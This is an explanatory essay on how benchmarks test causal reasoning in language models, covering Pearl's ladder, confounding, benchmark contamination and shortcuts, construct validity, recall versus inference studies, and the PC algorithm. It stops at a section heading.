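# Testing Causal Reasoning in Language Models

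## What a causal question asks and what a test can measure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict what comes next in text by training on very large amounts of it. People often ask them causal questions, such as whether a drug works, why sales fell or what a new tax would do. Researchers have built dozens of tests, usually called benchmarks, to measure how well the models answer such questions, and some of the scores now look very good. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that early models scored slightly above chance on CLadder, one of the most widely used benchmarks, and that recent ones regularly pass 90%.

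Researchers disagree about what those scores show. A model can answer that smoking causes lung cancer because that statement appears thousands of times in its training text. This is causal recall, which means answering a causal question from facts or associations learned in training. Causal inference means deriving the answer from the information given, including for a scenario that nobody has written about before. A model may also have picked up a regularity in how the test questions were written. Most of the difficulty in the field arises because all three can produce the same correct answer.

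### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Most of the formal tests take their vocabulary from work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others on the mathematics of cause and effect. The basic tool is the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where arrows run from the knob to the gas level it sets, from the gas level and the igniter to the flame they produce together, and from the flame to the meat it cooks.

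The graph shows which variables depend on which, and a structural causal model adds rules for how. One rule for the grill is flame = gas level × igniter, where the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise. With the gas on high (3) and the igniter not pressed, the flame is 3 × 0 = 0. Few things are that regular, so a rule usually includes an element of chance as well. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes each variable's value as f(PA, U), where PA stands for its direct causes in the graph (its "parents") and U for whatever else affects it.

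A confounder is a common cause of two variables. People who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache, but only because heavy drinking leads to both. Holding the amount of drinking fixed removes the correlation. A collider is a common effect of two variables. The flame of a gas grill is a collider because it depends on both the gas and the igniter. Normally, knowing whether the gas is on doesn't help someone work out whether the igniter was pressed. But someone who finds the grill cold and knows that the gas is on can conclude that nobody pressed the igniter. Looking only at cold grills therefore creates a correlation between two unrelated causes. This is why "control for everything" is bad advice, since holding a collider fixed produces a misleading correlation.

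An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, there is a flame regardless of the knob and the igniter. In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into the flame but keeps the arrow from the flame to the meat. Pearl writes this as do(X) to distinguish it from observing X. Someone can infer that the gas is on from seeing an ordinary flame, but not from a flame they just made with kerosene.

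A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, the flame was high and the meat came out well done, but if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare. To work out a counterfactual, we first use what actually happened to update our beliefs about the chance elements, then change the variable in question, and then run the rules again.

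*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges these kinds of question on three levels, now widely called the ladder of causation. The first level is association, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second is intervention, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache. The third is counterfactuals, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. Answering a question at one level requires information that the lower levels do not contain. For example, past sales figures don't settle what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises happened in different circumstances. Similarly, no experiment can go back and withhold a drug from people who have already taken it to see what would have happened to them without it.

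### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half of them severely. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild patients, 90% recover with the treatment and 80% without it. Among severe patients, 50% recover with it and 40% without it.

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
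| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (58% against 72%), even though treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points among both severely ill patients and the rest. Treated patients do worse overall because four in five of them were severely ill before treatment. Severity is a confounder because it makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely.

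To find out what the treatment does, one has to ask what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone. Half the patients would still be severe, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If doctors gave it to no one, the rate would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The difference, ten points, is the average treatment effect. Written generally, this is the adjustment formula:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, severity) × P(severity)

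The sum runs over the levels of severity, here mild and severe. The raw rate's error comes entirely from weighting each group by its share among the treated instead of its share among all patients, which gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) cites early Covid-19 figures in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

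The formula is right only because of the graph. Keep every number in the table, but suppose that "severe" now stands for a complication that develops after the decision to treat. Patients who get the treatment develop the complication 80% of the time, and the others 20% of the time. If treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, the raw comparison is now the correct one, and the treatment really does cut recovery from 72% to 58%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses about a similar pair of cases, no statistics could tell the two stories apart. (Tests that ask models to infer causes from correlations run into the same obstacle, in the form of equivalent causal graphs.)

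Identification means showing that the available data and assumptions are enough to compute a causal quantity. In the original story, this requires a record of severity, because the formula sums over severity. Without that record, an analyst would need another method, such as front-door adjustment or an instrumental variable.

Counterfactual questions about the same patients are harder still, such as whether a severe patient who recovered with the treatment would have recovered without it. Out of 100 severe patients, 50 would recover with the treatment and 40 without it. If the 40 are all among the 50, the treatment made the difference for only 10 of the 50 who recover with it, or 20%. If the two groups don't overlap, it made the difference for all 50 but kept 40 others ill. The table is compatible with anything from 20% to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives similar bounds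 for a man with asbestos exposure and lung cancer. Narrowing such bounds requires a full structural causal model, including its chance elements.

### Three routes to an answer

Suppose a test gives a model the figures and the graph from the original story and asks whether the treatment helps patients recover. Comparing the raw rates gives the answer no, while adjusting for severity gives yes. A model can also answer yes without using the figures, by recalling that medicine generally helps. A model that answers no has therefore probably compared the raw rates, but one that answers yes may have either adjusted for severity or relied on recall.

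A test author can separate the routes by changing which patients mostly get the treatment and whether it helps or harms. The harmful versions below swap the treated and untreated recovery rates within each group.

| Version | Mostly treated | Recovery under intervention, untreated → treated | Recall | Raw rates (treated against untreated) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | severe | 60% → 70% | helps | harms (58% against 72%) | helps |
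| B | mild | 60% → 70% | helps | helps (82% against 48%) | helps |
| C | severe | 70% → 60% | helps | harms (48% against 82%) | harms |
| D | mild | 70% → 60% | helps | helps (72% against 58%) | harms |

A benchmark made up only of version B would give all three routes full marks, so its scores couldn't show how a model reached its answers. A mix of A and B would still give full marks to recall, and a mix of B and C would give them to comparing raw rates. Adjustment is the only route that gets version D right, but a test made up only of version D would also reward a model that always answered "harms". An even mix of all four versions gives adjustment 100% and the other two routes 50% each, the same as random guessing.

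A model that looks only at the mild patients will also score 100% on the even mix, because the treatment has the same effect in both groups. To catch this, the author would have to write items in which the treatment helps the smaller group and does more harm to the larger one. Asking "by how much?" also helps. In version A, recall gives no definite figure, the raw rates give minus 14 points, and adjustment gives plus 10.

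### What would count as competence

Whether a model that gets such questions right is good at causal reasoning depends on which of several standards is used. The most lenient counts right answers, wherever they come from. This is enough for someone who wants to know whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, who only needs the answer to be true. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish fast "level-1" causal reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the context, from slow "level-2" reasoning, which can derive new causal knowledge. They mainly criticize models for being limited to level 1, but they grant that level 2 is not always better. But a model can meet the lenient standard by retrieval alone, so meeting it gives no reason to trust the model about a drug that came out last week.

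Testing causal reasoning requires questions that call for valid derivation in new scenarios. Recall helps least when the question is about a particular case. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) contrasts the general claim that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer with the question of whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, which general knowledge alone cannot settle. Formal tests such as CLadder go further and describe a small world in words, including its causal graph and probabilities, before posing a yes-or-no question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such tests are closed, because the problem statement supplies everything needed for the answer. A model that adjusts for severity when the question mentions it might still overlook how ill the patients were when analysing a real hospital's records.

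Another standard is consistency across linked questions. If a treatment helps mild patients, helps severe patients and doesn't change how many patients are severe, then it must help patients overall. Pearl calls this the causal sure-thing principle. In the original example, a model that only compares treated with untreated patients will answer yes for mild patients, yes for severe patients and no for everyone together. An examiner can catch this contradiction without knowing the true answers. But a model that recalls the answers will say yes all three times and pass, so consistency is a useful check but a poor standard on its own.

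Finally, a test can check whether a model acts successfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who occasionally has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency leads her to eat bananas, which she enjoys, and it also gives her migraines, which the bananas do not cause. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she doesn't, so judging by correlation, she should give them up. If she intervenes on whether she eats one, however, the chance is 26% either way, so she would lose something she enjoys without preventing any migraines. An agent that goes by the intervention probabilities will do better over time than one that goes by correlations. Successful action is persuasive evidence of causal competence, though a model can also choose well by repeating advice from its training data.

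A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Part of the disagreement over whether language models "really" reason about causes is about which standard to apply, and test scores can't settle that part.

### How a score can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, also warn about memorised partial answers and closely related information. In causal work, the leak can be indirect. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can appear to discover a causal graph without working it out. The model may recognise a well-known benchmark network and recall its structure, or the descriptions of the variables may reveal the structure.

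Procedural generation only partly protects a test from contamination. A program produces the items and their answers from templates and a formal model, so every test can have fresh names and numbers. But a program that writes thousands of questions from the same templates can give all of them the same shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Clarke and colleagues found one in CLadder's questions about average treatment effects. Many of these state the probability of an outcome without the treatment and with it, then ask whether intervening would increase (or decrease) the outcome's chance. A model can nearly always answer these correctly by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", without using the causal graph. A model that has seen old CLadder items may therefore have learned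 a shortcut that also solves new ones. Many public repositories hold copies of the data, and Clarke and colleagues see no way to rule out exposure for models whose makers keep the training text private.

Models can also take shortcuts on multiple-choice tests. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* that a model can pick the option whose wording most resembles the premise. In stories, it can assume that the later event is the effect.

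Some items may also be faulty, though such claims need careful checking. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports missing conditions, ambiguous questions and wrong answers in several causal benchmarks. Its CLadder example uses invented words: jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and the probability of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka positively affects kwox through yupt. The official answer is no, which appears to be right. The item rules out any unmentioned causal relationships, so jyka can affect kwox only through yupt, and the equal percentages mean that this effect is zero. The paper objects that the effect through yupt can't be calculated because the item gives no probabilities for yupt, but these aren't needed when yupt is the only route.

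### Construct validity

Psychologists have used the term "construct validity" since the 1950s for the extent to which a test's scores support claims about the ability it is said to measure. Benchmark authors have been slow to adopt the concept. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

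The evidence needed to show that a benchmark measures causal reasoning depends on what validity means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defended in 2004, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. For a causal reasoning benchmark, something in the model would have to perform causal inference, and differences in that ability would have to cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too demanding for language models, because research on their internal workings has so far mostly isolated narrow mechanisms, such as those for addition.

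Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. A score of 90% might justify the conclusion that a model can adjust for a confounder in a short word problem, but trusting the model with hospital data would need different evidence. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in defining the ability being tested.

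Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability through a network of expected relations to particular tasks and to other abilities. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. On this view, the ability to make causal inferences should carry over from one well-made set of causal problems to another and be distinguishable from knowing many facts. If the scores don't fit the expected pattern, the test or the theory is flawed, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the test.

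Existing benchmarks may not measure causal inference well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings from benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as rankings from benchmarks for the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. If causal benchmarks behave the same way, agreement between two yes-or-no causal benchmarks is weak evidence that either measures causal inference. Borsboom's strict account suggests an experiment that needs no second benchmark. Researchers could delete from each question some information that any valid derivation requires and see whether the score falls.

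### Criteria for a good causal benchmark

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks used to assess causal reasoning in language models. They concluded that models could solve a large share of them by retrieving knowledge, and that many tested only the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. A few had nothing to do with causation, such as one that asks whether Ed was convinced, given that "Ed remained to be convinced."

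They propose four desirable criteria, though they don't claim that all are necessary. A benchmark should be causal rather than correlative, dealing with interventions or counterfactuals. It should be open-ended, so that the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list. It should be scalable, so that the benchmark's author can add factors one at a time while keeping the same causal structure. They argue that one more variable should hardly affect a machine that has learned the right procedure. Finally, it should be non-retrievable, with fictional or uninformative content that no one can look up. The treatment example would meet these criteria if it asked for the size of the effect under intervention, came in versions with two or three confounders, and used invented words for the disease and the drug.

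The criteria conflict slightly. Removing familiar content prevents recall, but Yang and colleagues themselves object to a test that states its problems in bare letters, because people who didn't know the underlying algorithm might fail it too. A more serious problem is that none of the four criteria requires wrong methods to produce wrong answers. A test writer could satisfy all of them with problems in which doctors assign the treatment at random. The raw difference in recovery rates would then equal the effect of the treatment, and a model with no grasp of confounding would get full marks.

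## Recalling causal facts from text

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case that language models only repeat causal knowledge. They argue that a model answers a causal question correctly only when people have already written the answer in its training text. They start from a theorem that seems to rule out any causal competence in language models, then look for a loophole in it, because the models do get some causal questions right.

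### The causal hierarchy theorem

In the treatment example, the same table of patients fitted two causal stories with opposite answers. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that this ambiguity is normal. Zečević and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth probably explains.

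In their simplified version, four of eight countries are rich. One of the rich countries eats a lot of chocolate and has many laureates, one only eats the chocolate, one only has the laureates, and one has neither. The four poor countries have neither. Without data on wealth, an observer sees many laureates in one of the two chocolate-loving countries (1/2), but in only two of all eight (1/4). If wealth is the only link between chocolate and laureates, making every country eat a lot of chocolate leaves the chance of many laureates at 1/4. If chocolate itself makes the difference and nothing confounds the two, it raises the chance to 1/2. The observations fit both explanations, and more data in the same proportions would too.

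*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states formally that the structural causal models whose lower-level facts determine all their higher-level ones have measure zero, which roughly means that a model picked at random would practically never be one. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), no model's observational facts determine all of its interventional ones. The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which a description of fixed length covers every observational answer, while the interventional answers need on the order of n² bits.

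All this holds only if we make no causal assumptions. Someone who knows that wealth is the only link between chocolate and laureates can get the right answer from data on the same eight countries.

### The loophole

Zečević and colleagues ask what happens when the data themselves contain the causal assumptions. For example, one could learn that altitude affects temperature by recording both at many places and running a causal discovery method on the measurements, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. The training text of OPT, one of the models they tested, included more than 6 GiB of Wikipedia.

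In such text, the statement that altitude affects temperature often appears with the question of whether it does. Editing one would not change the other, so neither causes the other. They have a common cause in the physical world, which led people to write both. A model that learns to predict text can pick up this association, which is on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, and use it to answer a question from the second level.

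They call the process behind such text a "meta" structural causal model. One model is meta with respect to another if its observational distribution can be used to answer questions about interventions in the other. In the chocolate example, the meta model has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of the first model. That graph has no arrow from chocolate to laureates, so anyone who observes it can conclude that forcing people to eat chocolate would leave the chance of many laureates at 1/4.

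The 1/4, however, comes from the countries, not the graph. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that neither the observational distribution nor causal assumptions alone can answer interventional questions. A model that has read that severity confounds treatment and recovery still needs the patient numbers to calculate that the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

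Zečević and colleagues move from the loophole to a much stronger conjecture. They suggest that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. Proving this would require finding the meta model behind the text, showing that the causal facts are the best answers by the training objective, and showing that models give those answers. They consider the first two infeasible, or nearly so, and test only the third.

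### What the models answered

The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. One set had 36 questions about everyday physics, such as where a ball ends up if someone puts it on a tilted board above a bucket. Another had 20 questions about causal chains of letters ("If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?"), some with the statements shuffled. A third had 15 questions about causal chains of words, some of them invented, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". For the chains, the researchers also tried putting up to eight worked examples before the question, and the table gives each model's best result.

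| Model | Physics | Letter chains | Letter chains with examples | Word chains | Word chains with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 75% | 47% | 60% |
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 80% | 27% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | not reported | 87% | 100% |

Always answering "yes" would have scored 75% on the letter chains, more than any of the three original models scored without examples. The worked examples made Luminous and OPT more likely to give the same answer to every question, so their improvement is little evidence of better causal reasoning. OPT got 16 of the 20 right with four examples and 6 with five.

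These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 already answered every letter chain correctly in 2023. But it may have seen the questions in training, because an earlier version of the paper was online before OpenAI trained it and the researchers had sent their questions through company interfaces. Yang and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell how much of newer GPT models' near-perfect performance on these questions comes from better models and how much from memory. Newer models have also done well on other tests. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4 made no errors when reading causal relations off small random graphs described in the prompt. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Vervoort and Nikolaev used diagrams of cells that trigger one another, a standard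 tool in the philosophy of causation. They found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini could correctly identify causes in cases that philosophers still argue about.

The results with invented words are hard to reconcile with the conjecture. GPT-4 got all six purely imaginary chains right without any examples, and the researchers don't list this set among those it may have seen in training. Presumably no one had ever written that Quab causes Wahrg. The training text probably does contain the general rule that causes chain together, and a defender could argue that GPT-4 relied on it. But applying a general rule to a new case is a simple form of causal inference, which the conjecture was supposed to exclude.

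The evidence for recall is better in the other half of the study, where models only had to know facts. Zečević and colleagues took six small networks with accepted causal graphs, on subjects such as cancer and driving, and asked the models about every pair of variables in five wordings, from "Are X and Y causally related?" to "Does X influence Y?". The graphs built from GPT-3's answers changed considerably with the wording. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented arrows. GPT-3 scored between 0.11 and 0.47. GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on the five networks where they graded it, and beat GPT-3 on each.

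They nonetheless describe GPT-4 as just "as bad" here, and a simple count of wrong arrows supports this. On the cancer network, GPT-4 averaged 7.4 errors, against 7.0 for GPT-3. The standard version of that network has only four arrows, so answering "no" to everything would have produced four errors. On the sixth network, about a burglar alarm, GPT-4 objected that it knew nothing about the John and Mary who might call when the alarm goes off. This objection seems reasonable, and the researchers did not grade that network.

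They also built a lookup system to test how well recall alone could answer the questions. It stored 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, along with the reverse of each pair, and answered each question by finding the most similar stored statement. The database contained "smoking causes cancer", and the system answered the question about that link correctly in all five wordings. When asked whether driving style causes changes in remaining fuel, it matched the question to the reversed statement that lack of fuel causes driving, and answered incorrectly. Retrieval by similarity can therefore produce correct causal answers without reliably distinguishing cause from effect. This doesn't show whether language models work the same way, since the researchers designed the lookup themselves.

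### Does the theorem apply to reports of experiments?

Some researchers still think the theorem settles the question. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) argues that a language model trained only on passive, first-level text cannot reason about interventions, and that its apparent successes are mimicry. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, gives the example of Murcia, Spain, where church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Drought explains the correlation, because it led people to pray and tended to precede rain. A system that learns only correlations can't distinguish this explanation from one in which prayer causes rain, so Tiehen concludes that it needs causal assumptions it did not learn from data.

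This argument holds for a table of prayers and rainfall, but a language model can also read the economists who explained the correlation by drought. It might also read a medical journal's report that doctors gave a drug to 500 randomly chosen patients and 70% recovered. The report gives the recovery rate under intervention, which ordinary hospital records don't. With respect to the drug, text like this isn't purely observational data, so the theorem's premise fails. The report is still a sequence of words like any other to a program that predicts text, so the theorem does limit what the program can infer about interventions on the words, such as the effects of editing the article.

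Pearl came to much the same view. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, he said that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information from the upper levels. Tiehen cites this interview as support for extending the limitation to language models, but it supports that only partly. Pearl did say that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own. After some prompting, he had got it to explain that a prisoner facing two riflemen would have died even if one had held fire. He predicted that it would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. Experiments can test this prediction about how well models generalise.

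In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small program only by having it imitate an expert. The expert intervened on each of five variables, A to E, to see what it affected, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training examples, D never affected E. The researchers then let the program experiment on new systems in which D was the main influence on E. It found the link, used it and earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than those of simpler strategies, including two based on correlations. The program had learned a method from the expert for finding and using such links, since it can't have recalled this one from its training.

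They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to experiment on objects to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. After four examples involving two of these features, it could find the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. This is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the examples in the prompt demonstrated the method. Still, it counts against the claim that a language model can only repeat causal facts it has read.

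Training a model on experimental evidence doesn't guarantee that it will use that evidence well. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models from scratch on numerical records from artificial worlds and tested them on 50 worlds in which a hidden confounder made a helpful cause look harmful. In the main comparison, all the training questions were about interventions, and the models differed in the four records that accompanied each question.

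| Records supplied | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row doesn't really show a weakness in the model, since observations alone don't reveal the causal direction in these worlds. The second row is more informative, because those models had experimental results and still often followed the correlation. When Xun removed the observations at test time, without retraining, the model got seven of nine worlds right, so it had the ability and the observations were suppressing it. The main models had only about 26 million parameters and were not trained on ordinary text, so large language models may behave differently. But a chatbot trained on thousands of clinical trials could in principle make the same mistake by following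 a correlation in a spreadsheet of hospital records.

### The Tübingen pairs

Many tests don't require language models to go beyond recall, even if they can. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, with measurements of each. Joris Mooij and colleagues published them in 2016 to test whether an algorithm could tell from the measurements which variable was the cause. Language models usually get only the variables' names. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, which reproduced earlier results by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, GPT-3 chose the correct cause 80% of the time, GPT-3.5 89% and GPT-4 96%.

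Nobody can derive the direction from two names alone, so a right answer has to draw on prior knowledge. It could be knowledge about mountains, or it could be knowledge of the dataset, which had been public for years. Kıcıman and colleagues checked for the second kind, and Yang and colleagues report the result: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the dataset, or a large part of it. A model could therefore score 96% by remembering the answer key. (Renaming the variables or building questions from recent news makes this harder.)

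The answer key is partly guesswork. Mooij and colleagues don't guarantee that all of it is correct, and Zečević and colleagues point to pair 85, which asks about the week when a cow's milk was measured and the milk's protein content. If a model agrees with the official answer where that answer is doubtful, this is better evidence that it has seen the key than that it knows the subject.

### Putting recalled knowledge to use

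One reply is that recalled causal knowledge is still valuable. Most people who know that it gets colder higher up have never compared thermometer readings, and Pearl remarked in the same interview that people learn a lot about causes from books. Zečević and colleagues treat learning from measurements as "understanding" and learning from reading as mere "knowing", but by that standard most human causal knowledge would also be parroting. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) explains that recall is often reliable because scientific text is written by people who understand the causes, so its regularities match real ones. A weakness of this explanation is that models also learn from writers who don't understand the causes. Despite their criticism, Zečević and colleagues recommend language models as a head start for other methods.

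In *DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 reads the names and descriptions of the variables in a dataset and drafts a causal graph. A statistical program then checks whether the dependences the graph implies appear in the data, and GPT-5.2 decides how to revise the draft where they don't. On six variables from weather stations, such as sunlight and the dryness of the air, the final graphs had an average F1 score of 0.75, against 0.50 for the best conventional method. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, the scores were 0.21 against 0.18. The method also scored highest on every dataset from computer monitoring, with scores from 0.42 to 0.82.

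The conventional methods used only numbers, so the comparison mostly shows how much information the descriptions contain. The accepted graph for the weather data came from a human expert, which also favours a system that has learned from expert opinion. KaPatel and colleagues give no separate scores for the first drafts, so it is unclear how much the data helped.

GPT-5.2 was tested to see whether it had memorised the published graphs. When given part of a distinctive sentence from each benchmark paper and asked to finish it, the model made up a wrong ending every time. It also failed to name the right paper when shown the variable descriptions.

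The failed completions are decent evidence that GPT-5.2 can't recite those sentences when prompted in that way, but they don't rule out that it has learned the graphs. It could have learned a graph from a data file or from a later paper that reused it. It might also complete another sentence, or the same one with a longer opening. Trying the probe on papers the model is known to have memorised would show how often it succeeds, and therefore how much a failure means.

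Changing the descriptions gives better evidence. For the chemical plant, KaPatel and colleagues removed the descriptions and left only the labels X1, X2 and so on, which the published graph also uses. The F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07. They take this as strong evidence against memorisation, but many papers label their variables X1 and X2, so a model that had memorised the graph might still have failed to recall the right one. For the other datasets, they replaced the names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the dataset's name. The weather score was 0.79, slightly higher than before, and only the scores for one message-handling system dropped noticeably, from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49. So the method doesn't seem to depend on the original wording.

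KaPatel and colleagues attribute its success to reasoning about what the descriptions mean. However, a model that reads a paraphrase of "sunlight" and "air temperature" can still recall that the sun warms the air, so the result is evidence against memorization of the benchmark but not against recall of causal facts. This may not matter to an engineer, as long as the recalled facts hold for the system at hand. The statistical check will catch some that don't, but it looks only for missing and superfluous arrows, so it can miss a reversed one. If GPT-5.2 drew the arrow from temperature to altitude, the check would find nothing wrong, because the two would still be correlated.

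## Inferring causes from stated correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test called Corr2Cause that uses lettered variables, so knowing real causal facts, such as that the sun warms the air, doesn't help. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the task is to decide whether a causal claim must follow, given that no unmentioned variables are involved. In one short item, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, and the task is to decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

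It does, but seeing why takes some theory about how causal graphs produce correlations.

### d-separation and Markov equivalence

D-separation is the rule for working out from a causal graph which variables are independent. We trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether each path is open. A chain, such as gas → flame → meat, is open unless we hold the middle variable fixed. A common cause, such as the heavy drinking in the headache example, also leaves the path open unless we hold it fixed. A collider, such as the grill's flame, closes the path unless we hold fixed either the collider or something that depends on it, such as how well done the meat is. A path is closed if any step in it is closed. If every path between two variables is closed, they are d-separated and therefore independent.

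To infer a graph from independences, we also have to assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph d-separates them. This assumption can fail. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure directly but also causes weight gain that raises it by exactly as much, the drug and blood pressure will look unrelated. Corr2Cause, like much work on causal discovery, assumes that such exact cancellations don't happen.

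Even then, several graphs can fit the same facts. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. This happens exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked causes. In the treatment example, severity, treatment and recovery are all linked to one another, so all six ways of drawing the three arrows without a cycle are equivalent. No statistics could therefore distinguish the two versions of that story.

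### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, infers as much of the causal graph as a list of independences can determine. It assumes no hidden common causes.

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or with some other variables held fixed. Note which variables, if any, had to be held fixed.
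3. Find each pair of unlinked variables that both link to a third. If separating the pair did not require holding the third fixed, it is their common effect, so draw both arrows into it.
4. Give any remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. Repeat until nothing changes.

In the short item, A and B are independent even when no variable is held fixed, so step 2 removes the line between them and leaves A–C–B. C is their common effect (A → C ← B), because any other arrangement of the two arrows would make A and B correlate through C. Only this graph fits, so the claim that A directly causes C is valid.

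Now suppose all three variables correlate, but A and B become independent given C. Step 2 again leaves A–C–B. This time A and B are independent only when C is held fixed, so C can't be a collider, and three graphs remain.

| Claim | A → C → B | A ← C ← B | A ← C → B | Must it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directly causes C | true | false | false | no |
| C directly causes B | true | false | true | no |
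| A and B have a common cause | false | false | true | no |

The algorithm leaves both lines without arrows, because the information given doesn't settle either direction.

Step 4 matters once there are more variables. For example, we could add a variable D to the short item that is linked only to C and is independent of A and of B once we hold C fixed. An arrow from D to C would make C a common effect of A and D, which step 3 has ruled out. The arrow must therefore run from C to D, so A indirectly causes D.

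With real data, an analyst first has to estimate the independences from a limited sample. *CauTion* (2026) notes that the PC algorithm is sensitive to errors in those estimates, and that the errors carry over into the arrows of the causal graph. Corr2Cause states every independence exactly, so it tests only the deduction from independences to causes.

### Over 200,000 items

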